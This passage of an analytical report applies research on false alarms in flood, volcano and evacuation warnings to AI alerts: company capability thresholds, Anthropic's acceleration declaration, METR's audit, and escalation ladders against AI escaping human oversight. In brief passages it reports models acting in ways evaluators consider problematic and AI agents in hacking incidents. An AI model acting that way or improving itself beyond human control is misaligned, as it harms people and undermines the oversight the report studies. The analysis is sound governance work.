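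Roulston and Smith acknowledged that the link between the threshold and compliance is poorly understood, and that people's decisions also depend on what their neighbours do. They concluded that forecasters should publish only probabilities. Issuing a yes-or-no warning requires guessing the public's costs and its tolerance of false alarms, whereas people who know the probability can apply their own C/L. The experiments support this advice for costly and unusual precautions. But an authority deciding whether to close a beach or order an evacuation has to choose one threshold for everyone.

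### When trust rises and falls

In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance depends on a fixed policy. Sawada and colleagues instead let trust change after each warning. They simulated 1,000 years of floods on an imaginary river. Each year, a forecasting system estimates the chance that the river will rise above a level at which it does damage, and issues a warning if that chance exceeds a threshold. How well people prepare depends equally on their memory of past floods, which fades by half in 25 years, and their trust in the warnings. Full preparation cuts the damage by 80% when the system has forecast the flood.

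Trust runs from 0 to 1, rising by 0.1 after a correct warning and falling by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. Under these rules, one false alarm makes the next correctly forecast flood about 8% more damaging, unless trust recovers first.

An earlier version of the model, by Girons Lopez and colleagues, included memory but not trust. If precautions were free, its best policy was to warn on almost any evidence. When Sawada and colleagues added trust, the best warning threshold was much higher, even with free precautions, because each false alarm increased the damage from later floods. They considered this more realistic because agencies do not warn all the time, even though earlier research had put the cost of precautions at only about 2% of the damage they prevent. They cautioned that this restraint suggests forecasters believe in the cry-wolf effect but doesn't prove the effect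 exists.

Trust mattered most where high levees made floods rare. People there forget what a flood is like, and forecasters have few chances to earn back lost trust with a correct warning. The best threshold also depended on which error damaged trust more. When Sawada and colleagues made a false alarm reduce trust by 0.8 instead of 0.1, forecasters needed a higher threshold, and the choice of threshold mattered more if their forecasts were accurate. Both values were assumptions, and Sawada and colleagues say that their treatment of trust is simple and that the data do not fully support it.

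When all three steps are 0.1, trust can rise over the long run only if correct warnings outnumber false alarms and missed floods combined. The strict warner in the earlier example has 12 hits and about 18 errors, and the sensitive one has 18 hits and 51 errors, so both would end up with almost no trust. With these steps, forecasters of American tornadoes would also have lost almost all trust long ago, yet most of the people Trainor's team interviewed thought that false alarms were rare. Trust may fall by less after a false alarm than it rises after a correct warning, or people may not count errors in this way at all. Sawada and colleagues also note that Ripberger's team found a long-term effect of false alarms but no significant short-term effect, which is hard to reconcile with trust that drops after every error.

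The simulations may help explain why field studies disagree. Total losses changed little near the best threshold because detecting more floods roughly offset the loss of trust. If national agencies already use a good threshold, comparing damage between regions might therefore show only a weak effect of false alarms. Sawada and colleagues recommend tracking how people's behaviour changes after recent warnings instead. Their explanation works better for studies of deaths and damage than for surveys like Lim's, in which people answered questions about compliance directly. Those surveys should have detected a large fall in compliance even if better detection had offset its effect on losses.

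Ardid and colleagues have suggested adding a similar measure of trust to their estimates of the value of volcano forecasts. For Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions causes a $20 million loss. A missed eruption then costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms.

They also tested a way to issue fewer alerts without raising the threshold. An alert stays in force until the forecast has been below the threshold for several days, so a brief dip doesn't split one alert into two. At Whakaari, an alert would have been in force on 118 of 1,645 days between 2015 and 2020, including the period before the December 2019 eruption that killed 22 people. The public would hear fewer warnings, but each closure would last longer, which could matter more to tour operators than the number of alerts.

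### When people expect false alarms

A warner's motives can also reduce compliance, even among people who have never experienced a false alarm. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, showed this with a game between an authority and a person who may have to evacuate. The authority has an imperfect threat detector and decides whether to order an evacuation. The other player sees only the authority's decision and chooses whether to leave. Both know how common threats are and how accurate the detector is.

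For example, suppose there is a real threat 10% of the time and the detector is right 90% of the time. Being caught in a disaster is a loss of 1,000 for either player. The evacuee loses 200 by leaving, but the authority counts that disruption as a loss of only 4 and loses another 4 by issuing the order.

After the detector signals a threat, the chance of a disaster is 50%. If the authority ordered evacuations only then, people would always leave, because staying would cost them 500 on average. When the detector is quiet, the chance is still 1.2%, so staying would cost 12 on average, more than the 8 that an evacuation costs the authority. An authority that could count on people to obey would therefore order them out even then. If it did so every time, the chance of a disaster after an order would be only 10%, and nobody would leave.

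In the game's equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the authority orders an evacuation after every threat signal and after about 35% of quiet ones. The chance of a disaster after an order is then 20%, which makes leaving and staying equally good, and people leave about 49% of the time. They escape about 46% of disasters, but would escape 90% if the authority could convince them that it ordered evacuations only after a threat signal.

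Rigos and colleagues recommend a more accurate detector. If it were right 95% of the time in this example, a quiet detector would mean a 0.6% chance of a disaster. The authority would no longer want to order an evacuation when the detector was quiet, and people would obey every order. Making orders more expensive to issue would also work, but Rigos and colleagues consider it wasteful. A published rule for issuing orders would solve the problem too, if people could check whether the authority had followed it. Rigos and colleagues also recommend announcing drills in advance, because surprise drills make real orders less credible.

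Rigos and colleagues did not test their game against data, and it depends on the strong assumptions that people cannot see the danger for themselves, cannot leave without an order, and know the authority's costs. In the game, the cry-wolf effect arises only if the evacuee minds the disruption more than the authority does. They therefore expect no such effect in a bomb scare at a railway station, where the authority has more to lose from an evacuation than the passengers do.

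The game also has no history, so people discount orders because they expect false alarms, not because they have experienced them. In real life, people may learn from earlier false alarms what an authority's orders mean. But many could ignore even the first order if they already suspect that officials would rather order a needless evacuation than risk blame for a disaster.

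## What AI alerts exist, and have any proved false?

Companies issue most AI alerts, usually by announcing that a model has reached, or may have reached, a level of ability they defined in advance. No government seems to have adopted an escalation ladder for AI acceleration. The closest to a false alarm is OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a text generator. It is still undecided whether OpenAI's 2025 biology alert was right, while its 2026 cyber alert came true by the company's own scoring. Nobody can yet score the November 2026 warnings about AI acceleration.

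### Company thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards they plan to add when a model has them. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and Critical in cyber security if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tests its own models, decides which level they have reached, and sometimes adds the safeguards before it is sure a model has reached a level.

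Some thresholds concern AI acceleration itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways of meeting the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One is for a single model to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic can declare the threshold met if it either observes or expects the doubling.

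OpenAI's 2025 framework set a much higher threshold for its top level of self-improvement. One way a model could reach that level was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. A threefold acceleration would set off Anthropic's alert without reaching OpenAI's top level, so someone who heard only that a company had "crossed its threshold" could not tell how fast research was moving.

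Meeting Anthropic's threshold does not stop any research. According to Zinner, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats from people and AI systems, test its models more thoroughly and publish reports on the risks. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to adopting alone.

### What governments can do with an alert

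Article 90 of the European Union's AI Act is the closest thing in law to a public warning system for AI. It lets a scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk to the Union or meets the conditions for a model with "systemic risk", a category with extra duties. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

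There seems to be no public record of the panel issuing a qualified alert by December 2026. But the panel sends its alerts to the AI Office, not the public, so it could have issued one without many people knowing. An alert about acceleration might also be hard to justify under Article 90, because the panel would have to point to a concrete risk from one model, and faster research inside a company is a trend across many models.

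Other channels are for reporting incidents that have already happened. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls an incident reporting hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Neither government seems to have said whether it has used the hotline. Incident reports can be mistaken, but they are less likely to prove false than warnings about something that may happen.

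Several people have proposed rules aimed at acceleration. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026), Olson describes a paper by 22 authors, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper calls for governments to see how far companies have automated their research, for mandatory incident reports, and for ways to pause some kinds of AI work. In one of its scenarios, a year of advances happens in weeks. None of the measures Olson lists depends on a measured rate of acceleration. Jackson, of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

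Amodei has made a more specific proposal, that Congress require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This would work as one level of a graded alert system, because a new model would trigger the wait and the agency could lengthen it on stronger evidence. But Congress has not passed the proposal. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, and the British government's November proposals, described below, set no graded triggers.

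### Testing four alerts

To score an AI alert, we need to know what event it warned of and when to stop waiting for it.

| Alert | Event it warned of | Date set for a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 held back, February 2019 | People misusing the model to write deceptive or abusive text | Review after six months |
| Biology rating for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Novices getting real help towards a biological threat | None |
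| Notice on GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | The model reaching OpenAI's Critical level in cyber security | None |
| Warnings about AI acceleration, November 2026 | AI speeding up AI research faster than people can oversee it | None |

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue text more fluently than earlier programs. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

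No wave of misuse followed, so the warning looks like a false alarm about GPT-2. Holding the model back could have prevented some misuse, but probably not much, because two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized model in August 2019. The underlying worry was sound, though, since people have used stronger models for spam and fake accounts. Similarly, if a flood forecast for Monday comes on Thursday, the National Weather Service's rules count the warning as false, but people whose cellars flooded might not.

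Headline writers reported in 2019 that OpenAI thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. OpenAI had made a weaker claim, but critics still bring up the episode when an AI company issues a warning. No survey seems to have measured belief in such warnings before and after 2019. Governments were evidently still willing to listen in 2023, when Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute, but by then they had seen ChatGPT.

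### The biology rating and the trial

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI treated its biological capability as High, although the company had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. Two months earlier Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with its model Claude Opus 4.

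*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published in February 2026, is the most relevant test. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together imitate the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic code. About half could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The main measure was whether participants completed the core series of tasks. In the AI group 5.2% did (about four people), compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five), so there was no sign on this measure that AI helped.

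But with so few successes, a trial of this size would probably have found no significant difference even if AI had doubled the completion rate. The researchers pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

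The trial weakens the case that AI models were already dangerous in novices' hands in mid-2025, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precaution was unnecessary. OpenAI had claimed only that the danger was possible, so evidence that it was absent could hardly prove the claim false, though it could make the precaution look unnecessary in hindsight. The public can learn little from the outcome because OpenAI gave no probability that anyone could check against later results. The trial also tested models from only one summer, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the much stronger models of 2026.

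### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level in cyber security. On 1 September it rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had given any model that rating. If the event warned of was the model reaching that level, the alert was a hit within 25 days.

OpenAI defined the level, ran the tests, issued the alert and judged whether it had come true. The rating may still be right, but OpenAI's own judgment is weaker evidence than a tornado on the ground. If the predicted event is instead a serious attack carried out with Astra, the alert has not yet been proved true or false. OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber abilities, so a year without such an attack would not show that the danger had been exaggerated, just as the quiet New Year in 2000 did not show that the Y2K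 danger had been.

The cyber alert became a confirmed rating in less than a month, but the only large trial has not confirmed the precautionary biology rating. In both cases OpenAI said, in effect, that it could not rule out a danger, a statement that can evidently cover very different probabilities.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met its acceleration threshold. Zinner traced how the wording developed. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and on 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time. On 10 November it said that it based its declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. It did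 not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

The day before that filing, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgment uncertain. That judgment is compatible with the filing because it covers a single model, while the filing is about where the research is heading.

The admission of 2 November matters as much as the alert, because an acceleration that a company notices only afterwards is a missed event. Warnings of acceleration therefore had a miss before they had a clear false alarm. More misses are likely if companies wait for benchmarks, because a benchmark result arrives after the research that produced the model. Using forecasts to declare the threshold met avoids some of that delay but makes a false alarm more likely.

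The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

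| Measure | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |
| Anthropic's version of a standard benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same benchmarks, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

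These estimates are almost exactly on Anthropic's line. If we treat the interval for the benchmark index as a range of probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. METR also drew on other evidence, so its own odds may be higher. Careful analysts could therefore disagree, from the same data, about whether an alert was warranted, as had already happened over the summer. In August Anthropic wrote that early signs pointed to an acceleration of less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by 15 July. Most of the researchers at both organisations who had worked on the question leaned towards thinking it had not.

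Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons could be true, but the public has to take the findings on trust.

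Reassurance about acceleration has also been hard to check. In February Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that claim in May and agreed with it, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It found the evidence in Anthropic's own report inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

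Whether the November alert was false depends on which event it is taken to predict. If the event is a doubling, the alert was about right, allowing for measurement uncertainty. If it is recursive self-improvement or a loss of human control, it has not happened, and Anthropic set no date by which to expect it.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold and that the acceleration could compound. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the audit or see the removed evidence. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. The growth in computing power has not sped up, so doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments.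 If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the effective amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the figure at perhaps ten times.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using its best internal model gave a similar number, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But METR found such self-reports hard to interpret, and Anthropic's came partly from informal polls.

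Cotra writes that if the speed-up keeps feeding on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It should be clear by the end of 2027 whether that extrapolation has failed. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the audit. The September paper, which has 22 authors, also describes an intelligence explosion as far from certain, because shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

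Some forecasts of AI acceleration have been too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Mowshowitz has long argued that AI is extremely dangerous, and he picked the examples, but they show that people who follow the subject closely can underestimate acceleration as well as believe false alarms about it.

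### The British prime minister's warning

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his response. He called for international agreement on four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

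Burnham's warning came from a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. He read parts of it to the MPs, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The institute wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but that it remained "highly uncertain" about this. The institute also had figures on a narrower trend, the length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself. That length had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

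The prime minister left out much of the institute's uncertainty when he put the warning in his own words. He said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", which sounds more like a prediction. As with Japan's earthquake advisory, a quiet period will damage the warning's credibility more if the public remembers the tipping point but not the uncertainty.

The warning also came with news of a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature showed that the attackers had used AI. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks may make people take the warning about self-improvement more seriously, but they are not evidence that it is right. If the attacks continue and self-improvement does not come, it will be hard to tell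 whether the warning has gained or lost credibility.

If Burnham's warning proves false, it will have burdened few people, because he asked governments to negotiate and companies to be transparent but did not order anyone to stop work. He set no date for the tipping point, so his warning cannot yet be judged true or false.

### Hype or a real danger?

People who accuse AI companies of alarmism often have different complaints. One is that the danger isn't urgent enough to justify a slowdown. The Indian Express reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and President Trump both disagreed when Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. Both have reasons to want fast progress, since Nvidia sells AI chips and Trump doesn't want to hold American companies back, but that doesn't make them wrong.

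Another complaint is that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. After Amodei's essay of 30 November, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker, which was itself scornful of Amodei, Le Pogam argued that rules made for companies that can afford large legal teams would let the leading companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also objected that Amodei had spent pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam is attacking the remedy and the people who would run it, so someone could accept the warning about acceleration and still agree with him.

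A company's warning about its own technology can also serve as advertising. Just before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that AI had doubled the pace of research, which is both a warning about risk and a claim about the company's prospects. But misleading investors in a prospectus is illegal, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to exaggerate.

People who take the warnings seriously reply that issuing them hurts the companies' own business. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also stopped using a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quoted Amodei as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay, which makes it a precaution.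 He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

This is a better argument than a plain assurance of good intentions. As in the evacuation game of Rigos and colleagues, a warner that loses something by warning has less reason to issue a needless warning. But only Anthropic knows how much it gave up. The company said that the delay had let it fix more than 18,000 security problems, which it might have wanted to do anyway. Its share price was up about 8% early on the day of the essay, so there is no sign that the warning hurt it, though one morning's trading is weak evidence because many other things move share prices.

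Defenders also point to incidents that came before the November warnings, including several well-publicised hacking cases involving AI agents. Olson reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, expects a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, some of them extremely severe, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. His forecast at least has a date, but he did not say how many incidents would confirm it.

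### What the public believes

No polls seem to ask people how far they trust warnings about AI, let alone ask both before and after an alert. The closest are surveys of general concern. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. AI companies and researchers issued many warnings in those four years, so the warnings have not obviously made people complacent. But people may worry about their jobs or their children's schoolwork and still think that talk of AI escaping human control is hype. To detect a cry-wolf effect, a poll would have to start before the next alert and ask about a particular warning, who gave it and what people would be willing to accept in response.

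## What does the hazard evidence imply for the early rungs of an AI escalation ladder?

If a government takes an early step against AI acceleration that imposes little burden and proves unnecessary, it will probably lose little credibility. Most of the drops in compliance that researchers have measured after false alarms were smaller than a quarter. Such a step, like requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, also hardly depends on people believing the warning. An early step that stops a company's work is riskier. Researchers have studied how households, nurses and students respond to false alarms, but hardly how companies, legislators or allied governments do.

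Some proposals start near the top of the ladder. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) would have the US government halt work on a dangerous system as soon as it detected signs of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) would start lower, with standard reports to governments and auditors on how far companies have automated their research. If the signs proved misleading, the halt would have delayed a company's progress by weeks or months, while the reports would have taken some staff time.

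### A small cost or a large one?

The argument that false alerts on the early rungs would do little harm to credibility rests on how little the precautions cost. Under the cost-loss rule, an official who thinks the next alert has only a 10% chance of being right should still want a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent. He could lose most of his trust in the warner and still support a reporting rule. Alerts would also be rare, perhaps one or two a year, so they would not wear people out as hospital monitors do. After no major earthquake followed Japan's first Nankai advisory, about three-quarters of people surveyed still wanted such advisories.

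A false AI alert may do serious damage to trust in later ones, because AI alerts are rare enough to make news and some people gain by calling them false. A company facing a halt benefits if legislators believe the last alert was a mistake, whereas nobody profits from discrediting a town's last tornado warning. Critics still bring up GPT-2 and the year 2000 problem as false alarms. Whoever issues the alert may have an interest too, as Anthropic did when it announced an acceleration just before selling shares. Katada and Murasawa reported that one false tsunami warning was enough to reduce evacuation markedly. Breznitz found that a cancelled threat did most damage to the credibility of the next threat when the two were of the same kind, as two AI alerts would be.

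Fear of crying wolf can also do harm. *how much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that people seem to dread being seen to cry wolf even once, even when the danger would justify many false alarms. The officials who held back before Hurricane Alicia had the same fear after one unnecessary evacuation.

More measurements support the view that false alarms do little harm, while the view that they do a lot of harm rests more on argument. This favours the optimists about reporting rules, because the precautions measured were, like reporting rules, fairly undemanding. The measurements don't settle much about a halt, where the arguments about opponents and motives are strongest and nobody has measured anything similar.

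### Who hears the warning, and who pays?

Households would have little to do at most rungs of an AI ladder. Action would have to come from company managers, the legislators who grant powers, and other governments that might match a restriction or take advantage of it.

Managers at an AI company are in some ways like air traffic controllers, who can check an alert against their own radar. The company knows more than the government about its own research, so a false government alert should not much change its view of the danger, though the company could cite it when disputing the next alert. Legislators and foreign governments can't check for themselves, so they have to decide whether to believe someone else's account of evidence that is often a trade secret.

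*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* shows how this can go wrong between two competing labs. Each lab has a private early warning system and decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk thresholds so high that even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. A lab that receives a warning may also suspect that its rival has exaggerated the danger, and a lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence can undermine trust in anything the two share. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence for itself.

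Disbelief in this model, as in the evacuation game of Rigos and colleagues, comes from suspicion about the warner's motives, so a warner could face disbelief at the first alert. If governments behave the same way, a perfect record would not be enough to persuade a rival state. The model is theoretical and concerns labs, but governments competing over AI have at least as much reason to be suspicious.

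The people who pay for an AI precaution are also different from the people it protects, whereas a family that evacuates both pays for the hotel and avoids the flood. The closest comparison among hazards is a volcano that attracts tourists, such as Whakaari. According to Ardid and colleagues, closures there mostly burden tour operators and visitors, while a missed eruption harms the people exposed and burdens the public agencies that have to respond. They say the operators may lobby against precautions. A few AI companies would pay for a halt, and they are much richer than tour operators and better able to lobby. Rigos and colleagues expect a cry-wolf effect only where the people who must obey mind the disruption more than the authority does, and an order to halt a company's training run fits that condition well.

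Legal power makes compliance depend less on credibility. A family can ignore an evacuation order, but a company will usually obey a lawful order to stop a training run even if its managers think the order is foolish. If the top rung is such an order, lost credibility does not directly reduce compliance. It matters earlier, when legislators decide whether to grant the power, and later, when judges review how officials used it and allies decide whether to do the same. If the top rung is a request, as under the voluntary White House accord, compliance depends directly on whether companies believe the warning.

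### Few alerts and slow verdicts

Issuing few alerts protects people from fatigue, but it makes each alert a large part of the record. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that the government's AI alerts are right half the time or a tenth of the time. She should put the chance that the next one is right at 30%. After one false alarm she should lower this to 24%, and after five, to 12%. If 30 of a forecaster's 100 past warnings were right, one more false alarm would lower his accuracy only from 30% to 29.7%.

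The legislator can lose confidence in the warnings and still support the early rungs. Even if her confidence falls to 12%, she should back any rung that costs less than 12% of the loss it would prevent. That would include reporting rules and perhaps outside audits, but a long halt might no longer seem worthwhile.

It may also take years to learn whether an AI alert was right, and we may never find out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we make strong assumptions about how growth will continue. Suppose an AI system's measured ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This pattern could continue indefinitely with ability remaining finite every month, even though it looks like growth that is about to become infinite.

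Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on Elo, the usual rating scale for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A government and its critics could therefore each choose a scale on which the other's claim about progress is wrong.

Chan and colleagues show how uncertain the forecast is. They use a number, *r*, to compare the growth in research effort with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, as long as nothing else gets in the way. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but for two of those fields the 90% ranges extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. A quiet year would do little to settle which outcome to expect, especially if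 AI had not yet taken over all the research.

Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up while companies shortened each round of improvement, hold steady at a faster pace once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. A warning of acceleration issued at the start would describe the early phase accurately but seem exaggerated by the end.

When it takes a long time to learn whether an alert was correct, the warner gets no credit for a correct one in the meantime, and opponents can announce a verdict whenever it suits them. The delay also partly protects the warner, because critics cannot prove the alert false either.

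Warnings are easier to check on the lowest rungs. A reporting rule hardly slows research, so officials can compare what they warned of with what happened, as forecasters can with a tornado. A 90-day wait or a halt may prevent the event and leave people arguing over whether the danger was real, as they did after the year 2000 computer repairs. A government that wants a record people can check should therefore attach dated forecasts to its reporting rules, and start before it needs to order a wait or a halt.

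### Five unneeded rungs: a check with assumed numbers

Suppose a government takes five early steps that all prove unnecessary, and each one cuts the remaining compliance by the same fraction, *c*. The share of compliance left is then (1 − *c*)⁵. To break even, the early steps must make the top rung 1 ÷ (1 − *c*)⁵ times as likely to work. The losses in this table are assumptions, because nobody has measured the loss from an AI alert.

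| Assumed loss from each unneeded rung | Compliance left after five | Factor needed to break even | A 50% chance that the top rung works must rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1.05 | 53% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 1.13 | 57% |
| 5% | 77% | 1.29 | 65% |
| 15% for the first, then 1% each | 82% | 1.22 | 61% |

The 2.5% row is the closest to a measured value. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, the group with many false alarms saw about three more than the group with accurate forecasts, and complied about 8% less. That is roughly 2.5% for each extra false alarm, in a ten-minute game played by people with no reason to distrust the source. The last row allows for the possibility that the first false alarm causes most of the loss in compliance, as the Japanese tsunami study suggests.

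Early rungs could plausibly make up for losses of this size by helping the government notice a real acceleration in time. Suppose the chance that it notices in time is 45% without company reports and 60% with them. The top rung can work only if officials use it in time, so the reports alone raise its chance of working by a factor of 1.33, enough to offset the loss in every row of the table. A speech about a tipping point, or a warning that gives officials no new information or powers, brings no such gain to offset its losses. This is a reason to choose early rungs that make the later ones work better.

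The result changes if the top rung is already likely to work. If its chance of working is 80%, raising that chance cannot make up for five losses of 5%, because it would have to exceed 100%. The early steps would then be worthwhile only if they prevented enough harm directly.

The loss is smaller when legal power backs the top rung. If only a third of that rung's effect depends on voluntary cooperation, five losses of 5% reduce the effect by about 7.5% instead of 23%, and the factor needed falls from 1.29 to 1.08.

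The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that all five alerts prove false and that trust never recovers between them. It is too optimistic if losses grow with each alert, or if one unpopular halt leads a legislature to repeal the whole ladder, including the later rungs.

### What AI governance papers propose

Writers on AI governance have paid little attention to false alarms. Chan and colleagues do not discuss them, although their proposals resemble an escalation ladder. They place outside evaluators, some working inside companies, above reporting, followed by limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period and options to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They want governments to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They also ask governments to weigh the drawbacks of delayed progress and the risk of abuse, such as a rule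 that slowed every company except a favoured one. They concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky" and leave it for later research.

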